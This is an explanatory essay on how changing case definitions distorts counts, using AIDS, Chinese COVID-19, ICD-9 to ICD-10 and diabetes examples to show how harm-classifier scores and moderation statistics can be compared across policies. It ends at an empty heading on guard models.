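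The overall rise of 3% may not have been real. CDC had no data on how long people with the three added illnesses would take to develop an illness from the old definition, so it kept these people in the estimates. They made up 4% of the 1992 estimate and 8% of the 1993 one. Without them, the estimates fall by 1%, from about 57,600 to 57,000. Excluding all of them overcorrects, because some would have developed an old AIDS illness anyway, but the safest reading is that the epidemic was roughly flat by the old definition.

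The model also could not have stayed reliable for long, because it depended on a stable interval between a low CD4 count and illness. *Improving the Representativeness* notes that this interval became highly variable as combination drug therapy spread.

Detailed records also let researchers apply a new definition to earlier cases. *Early prediction of median survival among a large AIDS surveillance cohort* applied the 1993 definition to people in California's registry who were diagnosed before 1993, dating each case from the first condition that would have qualified. This method can change the dates of cases already in the registry, but it can't find people whom nobody reported at the time. *Survival of AIDS patients in Sao Paulo-Brazil*, a study of patients at one clinic between 1988 and 2003, could not apply the latest definition to every case because the records lacked enough information.

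### Seven Chinese definitions of COVID-19

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020. In *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020) estimated how much three of the changes increased the share of infections that became confirmed cases. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

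| Version | Issued | Main change | Estimated increase in the share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 15 | Required a link to Wuhan, four clinical signs and a match by genome sequencing | Starting point |
| 2 | January 18 | Accepted a PCR test; no longer required that antibiotics had failed | 7.1 times (4.8–10.9) |
| 3 | January 22 | Changed only the grading of severity | None |
| 4 | January 27 | Accepted links to other affected areas; required two of three clinical signs | 2.8 times (1.9–4.2) |
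| 5 | February 4 | Allowed suspected cases with no known link; in Hubei province, added diagnosis by symptoms and chest imaging | 4.2 times (2.6–7.3) |
| 6 | February 18 | Removed the separate Hubei category | Not estimated |
| 7 | March 3 | Accepted antibody tests | Not estimated |

Multiplying the three central estimates gives a factor of about 83, so version 5 would have counted about 83 infections for every one that version 1 would have counted.

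The researchers couldn't sort the cases by criterion, as the CDC had done, because they had only daily totals from a report by the World Health Organization and China. The report gave the number of people who fell ill and the number of cases reported each day up to February 20. The researchers therefore worked out the effect of each definition from the shape of the curve.

1. They assumed that infections grew exponentially at first, with a single change in the growth rate after the lockdowns that began on January 23. They allowed for the time between infection and symptoms, about five days on average. Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of China each had their own growth rates.
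2. They assumed that each new definition multiplied the share of infections counted by a fixed factor, the same everywhere in China.
3. They allowed for a backlog. Someone who fell ill on January 25 might not enter the statistics until after January 27, when version 4 applied. Their preprint, *Impact of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, explains that for each of the ten days before a change, the new definition had a partial effect, equal to the probability that a person who fell ill that day was reported on or after the date of the change. The average delay from illness to report was 8.6 days.
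4. They fitted the growth rates, the delay and the three factors together. Exponential growth gives a smooth curve, so the model attributed sudden steps near the dates of new versions to the definitions.
5. They used the factors to restate the earlier counts as if version 5 had always applied.

In simplified form, without the backlog, the number of cases who fell ill on day *t* under version *v* is

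$$C_t = p_v \, I_0 \, e^{rt}$$

where $I_0$ is the number of new infections on the first day, *r* is the growth rate and $p_v$ is the share of infections that version *v* counts. To restate a day's count under version 5, one multiplies it by $p_5/p_v$. That factor is 4.2 for a day under version 4, about 12 under version 2 and about 83 under version 1.

China had reported 55,508 confirmed cases by February 20. Tsang and colleagues estimated that version 5 of the case definition, with enough testing, would have produced 232,000, with a 95% interval of 161,000 to 359,000. Correcting for the changes in definition also lengthened the epidemic's estimated doubling time before January 23 from 3.6 to 4.5 days, depending on the region, to 7.0 to 8.7 days. Using the uncorrected growth rates would have given an estimate of 2.8 to 3.5 people infected by each early case, instead of 1.8 to 2.0.

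The interval of 161,000 to 359,000 covers only uncertainty within the model. Allowing the backlog to reach back 15 days instead of 10 raised the central estimate only slightly, to 253,000. Other assumptions are harder to check. The model uses the same factor for version 5 across the country, although Hubei had its own rules. Laboratories were also expanding their testing during these weeks, and the model can't separate the effect of a wider definition from that of more tests. For instance, version 2 relaxed the clinical criteria and also allowed PCR, a much more practical test than sequencing a genome, so the factor of 7.1 probably reflects both changes. The researchers also could not find out which definition doctors in Wuhan had used before January 15, although those early weeks received the largest correction.

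The result has some outside support. The model implies that 92% of cases before January 23 went undetected, and a separate study cited by Tsang and colleagues had put the figure at about 85%.

### What each repair would need on a moderation platform

A company that counts harmful posts would face the same problem whenever it revised its policy. Recording which criterion each case met is the better solution, but it has to be set up before the change. Modelling backwards requires no records beyond the published totals, but it depends on a good estimate of what the curve would have looked like without the change.

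That makes the Chinese method a poor fit for moderation. An uncontrolled epidemic tends to grow exponentially for a while, but harmful posts follow no comparable pattern, and an election or a terrorist attack can double their number overnight. If such an event fell in the same week as a policy change, a model could not reliably separate their effects.

To compare counts across a change of definition, a platform would need to record every category that a post falls under. Suppose it finds 10,000 harmful posts in June, adds a category for dangerous medical advice on July 1, and finds 16,000 in July. With complete records, staff can see that 9,800 of the July posts would have counted in June, so harm by the old definition fell by 2%. But if 600 of those 9,800 posts also contain dangerous medical advice, and the software stores only one category per post and files them under the new one, the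 old series shows 9,200 posts, a fall of 8%. The CDC missed AIDS illnesses in the same way, in people whom clinics had already reported for a low CD4 count.

The platform could also create a backlog by searching its archive for dangerous medical advice in July and counting years of old posts in that month's total. If it introduced a new classifier on July 1, it would be in the same position as China in January 2020, when a new test and a new definition were introduced together.

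Each label therefore needs at least these fields:

| Field | Example | Possible error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition version | Policy 4, in force from July 1 | Staff mix labels made under different rules |
| Every criterion met, and any exemption | Harassment; medical advice; no exemption | Nobody can continue the old series |
| Classifier version and threshold | Model 7, flags above 0.6 | A more sensitive model looks like a rise in harm |
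| Dates of posting and labelling | Posted May 3, labelled July 2 | A backlog looks like a surge |

A daily series, such as Pinterest's measure of harmful content, would need them for every day's sample.

Recording which criterion each case met is enough to recover the count under the old definition only if the new definition covers every case the old one did, as it did for AIDS. If a platform narrows its policy, a record of only the harmful posts will omit those that no longer count as harmful. The platform then also has to keep the posts it clears and its reason for clearing each one.

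A recent dataset, MFO-RedNotes, shows how this can work. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built it from 50,000 public posts on the Chinese social network run by their employer, Xiaohongshu. The posts concern hostility between men and women, and 20 professional moderators graded them as safe or as low, medium or high risk. To simulate a policy change, the company's safety experts wrote four exemptions. One covers expressions of sadness without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship, and another covers factual accounts of a single person that don't generalize to all men or all women. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, or 20%. The dataset keeps the original and revised labels for each post, and records whether an exemption applies and why.

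A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore get about one post in five wrong under the revised policy. Lu and colleagues trained a general-purpose model on the task, and under the original policy its precision averaged 77.2% and its sensitivity 76.6% across the four levels. Under the revised policy, these averages fell to 65.1% and 65.6%, although the content of the posts had not changed. On a public chart of monthly scores, the classifier would appear to have got worse.

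Their own system, CaseLaw, lost less than 2 points on either measure. It compares each new post with a library of posts moderators have already labelled and assigns a label by a vote among the most similar ones, so a policy change requires new labels in the library but no retraining. Part of its lead over the trained model comes from having the revised labels. To find the library posts that a new rule affects, moderators search by keyword and by similarity to a few examples, then review the results and keep a versioned list of the labels they change. Posts that neither search finds keep their old labels, so an updated library can still mix labels from two policies.

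MFO-RedNotes has both labels for every post because its creators planned the policy change in advance. A platform that didn't plan ahead can still recover some of this information if it stored the posts themselves. It can have moderators label a sample under both policies, which epidemiologists call double coding.

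## Deaths coded twice: the bridge from ICD-9 to ICD-10

Epidemiologists use double coding to track causes of death when the classification rules change. Countries classify deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) revises every decade or two. The United States used the ninth revision, ICD-9, for deaths from 1979 to 1998, and the tenth, ICD-10, for deaths from 1999 on. At this change, as at the previous four, American statisticians classified one set of deaths under both the old and new revisions. Because the deaths are the same, this kind of bridging study measures only the effect of the change in rules.

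### How statisticians recoded the deaths of 1996

A doctor may list several conditions on a death certificate, but the main national statistics count only one underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9, and it changed some of the rules for picking the underlying cause. Under both revisions, coders pass over a condition that directly results from another on the certificate, but ICD-10 applies this rule to pneumonia much more widely. If a certificate lists both pneumonia and a stroke, coders might attribute the death to pneumonia under ICD-9 and to the stroke under ICD-10.

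For *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) took the death certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes, and ran them through new software that applied the ICD-10 rules. Their preliminary report covers 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total, because the software had rejected most of the others and staff had not yet coded them by hand. The completed file has 2,318,212 records, and all but 0.9% of them have both codes (Miniño and Anderson, *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*).

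The main result for each cause of death is its comparability ratio, the number of deaths under the new revision divided by the number under the old:

$$C = \frac{D_{\text{ICD-10}}}{D_{\text{ICD-9}}}$$

The final ratios for the table's four examples come from the completed file. CDC's *Comparability ratio* lists three of them, and the fourth, for septicemia (blood poisoning), can be calculated from counts in Richardson (2006), *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*.

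| Cause of death | Deaths under ICD-9 | Deaths under ICD-10 | Preliminary ratio | Standard error | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 0.0071 | 1.5812 |
| Septicemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | 0.0042 | 1.1900 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 0.9962 | 0.0005 | 1.0022 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.0018 | 0.6974 |

Most of these shifts have simple explanations. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and classified "Alzheimer's-type dementia" as presenile dementia, while ICD-10 accepts any mention of Alzheimer's. The rule about consequences moved deaths from pneumonia to septicemia, which also gained septic shock, a condition ICD-9 had classified as ill-defined. Suicide hardly changed because both revisions treat it the same way.

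The standard errors are small partly because the study is so large, and partly because both counts come from the same certificates. If *b* deaths belong to a cause only under the old revision and *c* only under the new one, a good approximation is

$$SE(C) \approx C \sqrt{\frac{b + c}{D_{\text{ICD-9}} \, D_{\text{ICD-10}}}}$$

Deaths that stay in the category add nothing to *b* + *c*, so the ratio is very precise for a cause that few deaths enter or leave, such as suicide.

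The preliminary report partly overstated that precision. Its 95% intervals were 1.540 to 1.568 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.995 to 0.997 for suicide, yet both final ratios fall outside them. Anderson and colleagues had treated their 80% of deaths as a random sample, but the missing records were disproportionately those that were difficult to process by software, and standard errors don't account for that kind of selection. The errors were too small to matter for most purposes, but a team testing harm classifiers could introduce larger ones by dropping the responses its annotators find hardest.

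Ignoring the ratios would have been much worse. Recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio of 0.6982 gives 64,144, which reduces the drop to 0.7%.

### Septicemia deaths in Wisconsin

A state can apply the national ratios to its own counts. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* uses septicemia as an example. Wisconsin recorded 317 deaths from septicemia in 1998 and 376 in 1999, a rise of 19%, which is statistically significant by the usual test. Multiplying the 1998 count by the ratio of 1.19 gives 379 deaths under the ICD-10 rules, so after the adjustment deaths fell by three.

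The department then calculated a 95% interval of 375.3 to 382.7 around the 379 and, since 376 lies inside it, concluded that deaths from septicemia had not changed substantially. The conclusion is reasonable, but the interval doesn't support it, because it covers only the error in the ratio. The calculation also multiplies by the ratio twice. The correct calculation gives an interval of about 376.2 to 381.4, which narrowly excludes 376, so by the department's own test mortality would have changed.

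The larger source of uncertainty is chance. Even if the risk of dying stays the same, the number of deaths varies from year to year, and the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, or about 18 for a count of 317. Anderson and colleagues give a formula that combines this variation with the error in the ratio. Writing *r* for a standard error as a share of the figure it belongs to, the adjusted count has

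$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = \sqrt{r_D^2 + r_C^2 \, (1 + r_D^2)}$$

For septicemia in Wisconsin, nearly all of the combined relative standard error of 5.6% comes from the death count ($r_D$ = 5.6%), because the comparability ratio adds so little ($r_C$ = 0.35%). Allowing for chance variation in both years, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 59 deaths to a rise of 54. Adjusting for the new coding removed a spurious change, but Wisconsin had too few deaths to rule out a real change of up to about 15% in either direction.

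### When a ratio does not carry over

Wisconsin's figures for Alzheimer's disease are harder to explain. The state recorded 513 deaths in 1998, or 797 after adjustment, and 1,169 in 1999. By the adjusted figure, deaths rose by 47% in one year.

Much of that rise may come from using a ratio that was three years old. Between 1996 and 1998, American deaths under the ICD-9 code for Alzheimer's rose from 21,397 to 22,725, while deaths under the code for presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672. ICD-10 moves nearly all of the second group into Alzheimer's, so the ratio grew even though neither set of rules had changed. Anderson and colleagues estimate that it was at least 1.69 by 1998 and could have been 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. A ratio of 1.9 would turn Wisconsin's 513 deaths into 975 and cut the rise to 20%. Guidance from Washington State warns that ratios may not stay constant over long periods,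 because the people who fill in death certificates change their habits.

A ratio can also differ between groups of people in the same year. For septicemia it was 1.19 across all ages but 1.38 (95% interval 1.24 to 1.52) among infants. CDC cautions against applying the overall ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, whose causes of death differ.

A ratio near 1 can be misleading too, because it gives only the net change. Richardson's counts show 3,507 malnutrition deaths under ICD-9 and 3,535 under ICD-10, a ratio of 1.01. But 1,015 of the original deaths left the category and 1,043 others entered it, so nearly 30% of the people in the ICD-10 group were not in the ICD-9 group. A study of who dies of malnutrition could therefore reach different conclusions under the two revisions.

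Richardson's main subject is what happens when a study compares two groups and the mix of old and new codes differs between them. Suppose a factory stopped using a dangerous chemical in the 1980s. Workers who were exposed to it will mostly be older and die earlier, so more of their deaths will have ICD-9 codes. Take ICD-10 as the reference and let *Se* be the share of a cause's ICD-10 deaths that ICD-9 also assigns to it. If $P_1$ is the share of exposed workers' deaths with ICD-9 codes and $P_0$ the share among unexposed workers, the study's estimate of relative risk is off by a factor of about

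$$\frac{1 - P_1 + P_1 \, Se}{1 - P_0 + P_0 \, Se}$$

The values of *Se* come from the 2,296,922 double-coded deaths. For renal failure, *Se* is 0.72. If 80% of the exposed workers' deaths and 40% of the others' have ICD-9 codes, the factor is 0.87, and a chemical that doubles the risk appears to multiply it by only 1.75. In the most extreme cases, the factor is 0.72 or 1.39, and the same chemical appears to multiply the risk by 1.44 or 2.78. For lung cancer, where *Se* is 0.99, the estimate is never off by more than 2%.

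Multiplying the ICD-9 deaths by the national ratio would remove this bias only if the ratio were the same for exposed and unexposed workers. Richardson recommends recoding all the deaths to one revision when a cause has poor comparability. The same advice applies to a company that compares harm in English and Spanish conversations but labelled most of the Spanish ones under an older policy.

Bridging studies can also compare two rules that are in use at the same time. *COVID-19 as cause of death* (Harteloh, 2025) examined all 51,288 Dutch death certificates from 2020 to 2022 that mentioned COVID-19, excluding those for accidents and other external causes. A WHO instruction written for surveillance made COVID-19 the underlying cause on 48,042 of them. The ordinary ICD-10 rules, as Harteloh applied them, did so on 25,173, a ratio of 1.91. The two rules agreed on 55% of the certificates.

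Nearly all the disagreement in the cross-tabulation comes from the 22,980 deaths counted only under the WHO instruction; just 111 were counted only under the ordinary rules. The ratio depends on Harteloh's decision to treat COVID-19 like pneumonia and pass over it when the certificate also listed a disease such as dementia as a contributing condition. Without that step, the ratio is 1.23. Harteloh prefers the ordinary rules because they are meant to identify people who died from COVID-19 rather than with it. A bridging study can measure how much the choice of rules changes the count, but it can't determine which rules are right.

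### A bridging study for two harm classifiers

Suppose one company builds classifier X to follow harm definition A, and another builds classifier Y to follow definition B. Each publishes an F1 score measured against its own definition, 72.6% for X and 79.9% for Y, so Y looks like the better classifier.

To check this, a team draws 10,000 responses at random from a chatbot's traffic. Annotators label every response under A and again under B, without seeing what the classifiers decided, and then both classifiers judge all 10,000. These are the results:

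| Reference labels | Responses | Flagged by X | Flagged by Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both A and B | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Harmful under A only | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Harmful under B only | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| Harmless under both | 9,810 | 49 | 49 |

Definition A classifies 100 responses as harmful and B classifies 150, so the comparability ratio of B to A is 1.5. If the chatbot's operator switches from A to B, the count of harmful responses should rise by half even if what the chatbot writes doesn't change.

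The ratio can adjust a count in this way, but it can't convert one classifier's score into a score under another definition, because that depends on which responses the definitions share. Suppose B contained all of A's 100 harmful responses and added 50 more. The ratio would still be 1.5, and X, if it still caught 90% of what A covers and 10% of what only B covers, would have a sensitivity of 63% under B. If A and B had no harmful responses in common, the ratio could again be 1.5, but X's sensitivity under B would be 10%. The team therefore has to score each classifier directly under each definition:

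| Classifier | Definition | Harmful share | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A (its own) | 1.0% | 90% | 0.59% | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| X | B | 1.5% | 42% | 0.86% | 42.6% | 42.3% |
| Y | A | 1.0% | 58% | 1.31% | 30.9% | 40.3% |
| Y | B (its own) | 1.5% | 90% | 0.54% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Judged by their own definitions, X and Y are almost equally accurate. Both catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag just over half a percent of harmless ones. Y has the higher F1 mainly because more responses are harmful under B, so Y makes 135 correct flags to X's 90, with a similar number of false alarms. If X kept its error rates but 1.5% of responses were harmful under its definition, its F1 would be 78.8%. The difference in prevalence accounts for about 6 of the 7 points between the published scores, and Y's slightly lower false alarm rate accounts for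 the rest.

We can also compare X and Y on just the 9,870 responses where A and B agree, which are in the first and last rows of the table of counts. There, X and Y catch the same number of harmful responses and raise the same number of false alarms. This comparison doesn't require choosing a definition, but it leaves out the disputed cases, which may also be the hardest to classify.

A company that has adopted definition B should still choose Y, since X would miss 58% of what the company wants to catch. Of the 87 responses X misses, 81 are harmless under A, so they aren't mistakes by X's own standard. A developer could fix those 81 misses by retraining X on B, but the other 6 responses are harmful under both definitions and X failed to detect them.

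Teams should publish both tables. Readers can calculate every score from the counts, but publishing the scores saves most of them the work. If a developer publishes only the top line for X or the bottom line for Y, buyers have to guess how well the classifier will perform under their own definition.

### What annotators add to the problem

The statisticians who recoded the deaths of 1996 did most of the coding with software, which gives the same answer every time, although a faulty table in it caused a small part of the fall in tuberculosis deaths. Unlike software, annotators who label responses under two definitions will make different mistakes in each round, and when harm is rare, small error rates have large effects. If annotators wrongly call 0.5% of harmless responses harmful in each round, they add about 49 false cases to both A's 100 and B's 150. The ratio of B's count to A's then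 falls from 1.5 to 1.33, and many responses seem to change category between definitions when only the annotators' judgement has changed.

The team can measure this by having annotators label some of the responses twice under A. If relabeling under A changes nearly as many labels as switching to B, the team can learn little about the definitions from the study. It also helps to have several annotators check every response that anyone labels harmful, since there will be only a few hundred.

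The team has to match the categories before calculating ratios for individual ones. Miniño and Anderson give the example of an old list of causes that combined accidents with adverse effects of medical care, which the new list separates. Dividing the new count for accidents by the old combined count would mostly measure the change in the list. They avoided this by assigning ICD-9 codes to every category in the new list. For harm classifiers, a ratio for "specialized advice" would have the same flaw if one taxonomy filed bad medical advice there and the other filed it under self-harm.

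### The same images under five policies

X and Y each follow one fixed definition. SafeEditBench, the benchmark in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, gives a model an image together with a written policy and asks whether the image is safe under it. Its creators started with harmful images from an existing test set and used an image-editing model to make a safe version of each one, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled the resulting 62 pairs under five policies. (The paper elsewhere gives the size as 128 images.)

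The share of unsafe images runs from 0% under the most permissive policy, L1, to 59% under the strictest, L5. L1 treats all the images as protected expression, including one of self-harm, while L5 forbids even a picture of a couple kissing. L3 and L4 are closer to ordinary social norms. The benchmark reports F1 for every policy except L1, where nothing is unsafe and accuracy takes its place. These are the scores of four models, in percent:

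| Model | L1 (accuracy) | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general-purpose | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4V-9B, general-purpose | 0 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 68.0 | 73.4 |
| QwenGuard-7B, guard model | 16.1 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 66.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.4 | 0 |

GLM-4V-9B has the highest L5 score in the paper's comparison of general-purpose and guard models. But its accuracy is zero under L1, which permits every image, because it labeled them all unsafe. A program that flagged everything would score about 74% under L5, slightly more than GLM-4V-9B did. Llama Guard makes the opposite error, passing almost everything, so it scores perfectly under L1. A test that used only one policy could have ranked either model first, depending on the policy.

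Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels for policy L5 raised its L5 score from 70.3% to 84.4% but lowered its accuracy under L1 from 47.5% to 40.7%. Fine-tuning on L1 produced a model that classified every image as safe under all five policies.

SafeEditBench has the layout that a bridging study needs, with one set of items, several definitions and a score for each combination. FlexBench has a similar layout, but its three definitions differ only in threshold. Neither benchmark can supply a comparability ratio for a platform. SafeEditBench pairs harmful images chosen for the benchmark with edited ones, so the share of unsafe items depends on that choice and would be very different in ordinary traffic.

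### How many responses to label

Random samples of traffic solve that problem but contain few harmful items. For the 10,000 responses in the example, the standard error formula gives 0.14 for the ratio of 1.5, so the 95% interval is about 1.25 to 1.80. The estimate of X's sensitivity under A is based on 100 harmful responses, and its interval is 83% to 94%. Narrowing that to 5 points either side would take about 140 harmful responses, which means labelling 14,000 responses in total. If only 1 response in 1,000 were harmful, annotators would have to label 140,000 responses, each of them twice.

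Comparing single categories takes an even larger sample. Anderson and colleagues generally published no ratio for a cause with fewer than 20 deaths under either revision. Syphilis barely met that threshold, with 33 deaths under ICD-9 and 21 under ICD-10, and the interval around its ratio of 0.64 runs from 0.40 to 0.87. If the 100 responses that are harmful under A were spread evenly over 14 categories, each would have about 7. Reaching 20 in each would take 28,000 responses, and more in practice because real categories are uneven in size.

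A more efficient design uses the classifiers to choose which responses annotators see. In the example, X, Y or both flag between 220 and 288 of the 10,000 responses, depending on how far their false alarms and misses coincide, or 22,000 to 28,800 in a million. Annotators could label 2,000 of the flagged responses and 8,000 of the others, and the team would weight each one by the number of responses it represents. Annotators would still label 10,000 responses, but more than 1,300 of them would be harmful under at least one definition, instead of 190.

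The design is weakest at measuring harm that both classifiers miss. The unflagged sample would contain at most about 15 such responses, each representing about 120 in the full million, so finding a few more or fewer would noticeably change both classifiers' estimated sensitivity. The team can reduce this problem by adding a third, deliberately oversensitive classifier to the selection or by labelling more unflagged responses.

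## Diabetes in 1997: two tests that found different people

As the malnutrition deaths showed, a comparability ratio can be close to 1 even when two definitions identify different people. This became a practical problem for diabetes in the late 1990s, when the American Diabetes Association (ADA) and the World Health Organization recommended different blood tests. Many people had diabetes according to one test but not the other. Researchers had given both tests to thousands of Europeans and then followed them for years, so they could also check which test better predicted death.

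### One disease, two blood tests

People with diabetes have too much glucose in their blood, which gradually damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. A doctor can measure glucose after an overnight fast, or use an oral glucose tolerance test, in which the patient drinks 75 grams of glucose and the doctor measures the level again two hours later.

In June 1997 an expert committee sponsored by the ADA lowered the fasting threshold and dropped the tolerance test from routine use. WHO soon adopted the lower threshold too, but it kept the tolerance test. The thresholds are in milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood plasma, with millimoles per liter in brackets:

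| Criteria | Fasting | Two hours after glucose | Preferred test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, before the change | 140 (7.8) | 200 (11.1) | Tolerance test |
| ADA, 1997 | 126 (7.0) | 200 (11.1) | Fasting test |
| WHO, 1999 | 126 (7.0) | 200 (11.1) | Tolerance test |

The last two rows have the same thresholds. The ADA still accepted a high two-hour result, but under its advice most people would never take that test.

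According to Mayfield (1998), in *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes Mellitus*, the committee preferred the fasting test because it is easier to perform, gives more consistent results, and predicted complications such as retinopathy (damage to the retina) equally well. In American survey data, the risk of retinopathy rose sharply once the two-hour level passed 150 to 180, but the committee kept the threshold at 200 because so much published research had used it. It then tried to make the two tests equivalent by choosing 126 as the fasting level that best corresponded to 200.

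CDC estimated that 12.3% of Americans aged 40 to 74 had diabetes by the new fasting threshold alone, compared with 14.3% by WHO's older criteria. Although the new threshold covered fewer people, CDC expected the number of Americans diagnosed to rise from 8 million to perhaps 10 million, because the fasting test was easier and doctors would use it more often.

### Who each test found

The DECODE study group (1999), in *Is fasting glucose sufficient to define diabetes*, pooled European data from 20 studies on 29,108 people who had taken both tests. Of those with diabetes by either test, 31% had a high two-hour level but a fasting level below 126, so a doctor using only the fasting test would have missed them. A review, *Diagnostic criteria of glucose intolerance and mortality* (2001), puts the share who were positive on both tests at 29%, which leaves about 40% who were positive only on the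 fasting test.

The totals alone don't show how much the two tests disagreed about who had diabetes. The fasting test found only about 15% more people than the two-hour test, but fewer than a third of the people found by at least one test were found by both.

The fasting test's specificity is misleading here too. The DECODE group used the two-hour result as the reference and found that the fasting test had a sensitivity of 49.0% and a specificity of 98.2%. But most people don't have diabetes, so even with a false positive rate of 1.8%, more people tested positive on the fasting test alone than on both tests.

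Other populations gave different ratios. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2013) reported that 274 people in Whitehall II, a long-running study of British civil servants, developed diabetes by at least one test. The two-hour test found 219 of them and the fasting test found 126, a fasting-to-two-hour ratio of 0.58 instead of 1.15. Only 71 people (26%) were positive on both. *Comparison of the fasting and the 2-h glucose criteria for diabetes* reported that the share positive on both was 37% in 11 Asian studies.

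The tests disagree partly because they pick up different kinds of patient. The DECODE group found in *Age- and Sex-Specific Prevalences of Diabetes and Impaired Glucose Regulation* that average two-hour glucose rises steadily with age, while fasting glucose does not. According to the 2001 review, the two-hour test tends to find older, leaner people and the fasting test tends to find obese people. If a country switched from the two-hour test to the fasting test, its typical diabetes patient could therefore become younger and heavier without any change in the population.

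Some of the disagreement is noise, though. Large studies usually test each person once, and according to WHO's *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006), repeat testing confirms only about 75% of the cases they find. If a second round of the same testing found equally many people, including 75% of those found in the first, 60% of everyone found in either round would be found in both. This is a rough yardstick, but it suggests comparing Europe's 29% with about 60% rather than 100%.

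### Which test better predicted death

To decide between the tests, the DECODE researchers used death, an outcome that didn't depend on either definition. They followed 25,364 people from 13 European studies, all of whom had taken both tests at the start, for an average of 7.3 years. *Glucose tolerance and mortality* (1999) reports the results as hazard ratios, which compare the death rate in one group with that in another. Men newly found to have diabetes by the fasting test died at 1.81 times the rate of men with normal fasting glucose, and the ratio for women was 1.79. By the two-hour test, the ratios were 2.02 for men and 2.77 for women.

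These figures don't settle the question, because some of the people with high fasting glucose also had high two-hour glucose, which might have accounted for their extra deaths. The researchers therefore compared people with similar fasting levels and found that the death rate rose with the two-hour level. Among people whose two-hour level was already raised, the death rate showed no trend with the fasting level.

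*Glucose tolerance and cardiovascular mortality* (2001) put both tests into one statistical model, using data on 22,514 people from 10 studies with a median follow-up of 8.8 years. Diabetes by the two-hour test multiplied the death rate by 1.73 (95% interval 1.45 to 2.06), and diabetes by the fasting test by 1.21 (1.01 to 1.44). Adding the two-hour result to the fasting result clearly improved the prediction, but the reverse did not.

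That is good evidence for the two-hour test if the aim is to find people at risk of dying. But the largest number of excess deaths was among people whom neither definition counted as diabetic, because their fasting glucose was normal and their two-hour level was raised but still under 200.

The two-hour test has less of an advantage for other outcomes. *Effects of Age and Sex on Estimated Diabetes Prevalence* cites an international analysis in which the two tests detected retinopathy almost equally well. WHO cites a review of 38 studies of people whose glucose was below the diabetic range, where fasting and two-hour glucose were similarly related to cardiovascular disease. So the choice of test depends partly on which outcome matters most, and following patients over time can't determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a cheaper test.

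WHO kept both tests in 2006, mainly because the fasting test alone misses about 30% of undiagnosed cases. It advised giving the tolerance test to anyone with a fasting level between 110 and 125. Later guidelines added a third test, HbA1c, which reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and let doctors choose among the three. *Mid-Term Outcomes After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, a 2026 study of heart surgery patients, still uses the thresholds of 126 and 200.

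Accepting a positive result on any of the tests ended most of the argument about which was right, but it made the number of cases depend on how many tests people take. *Prevalence of Abnormal Glucose Regulation according to Different Diagnostic Criteria* reports the results of all three tests in stroke patients with no history of diabetes. The two glucose tests found 398 cases, and adding HbA1c raised the total to 539. The same study is an even clearer example of tests finding different people despite nearly equal totals. The two-hour test found 370 people and HbA1c found 365, but 135 people were positive only on the two-hour test and 141 only on HbA1c.

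### Overlap and kappa

Two further figures can show whether definitions with similar totals agree on individual cases. Overlap is the number of items positive under both definitions divided by the number positive under either. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the definitions agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each definition's harmful labels, unchanged in number, were assigned to items at random.

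In the bridging example with classifiers X and Y, 60 of 10,000 responses were harmful under both definitions, 40 under A only and 90 under B only. The overlap is 60 out of 190, or 32%. The definitions agree on 9,870 responses, so $p_o$ is 0.987. By chance they would agree on

$$p_e = 0.01 \times 0.015 + 0.99 \times 0.985 = 0.9753$$

and kappa is 0.0117 / 0.0247, or 0.47.

Nearly all of the 98.7% agreement comes from the 9,810 responses that are harmless under both definitions. A definition under which no response was harmful would agree with A on 99.0% of the responses, which is more than B does, but its kappa would be 0.

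The same measures can be worked out for the two other cases considered earlier, in which the ratio would still be 1.5:

| Relationship between A and B | Ratio | Raw agreement | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B contains everything in A | 1.5 | 99.5% | 67% | 0.80 |
| The bridging example | 1.5 | 98.7% | 32% | 0.47 |
| Nothing in common | 1.5 | 97.5% | 0% | −0.01 |

Raw agreement changes by only two points between the best and worst cases, while overlap and kappa show the difference clearly. When harm is this rare, kappa is also close to the F1 of one definition scored against the other. A classifier that applied B perfectly would have an F1 of 0.48 under A.

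Kappa depends on prevalence, so a kappa from a test set where half the items are harmful isn't comparable with one from live traffic. Overlap excludes items that are harmless under both definitions, so adding more of them doesn't change it.

### Three guard models on the same answers
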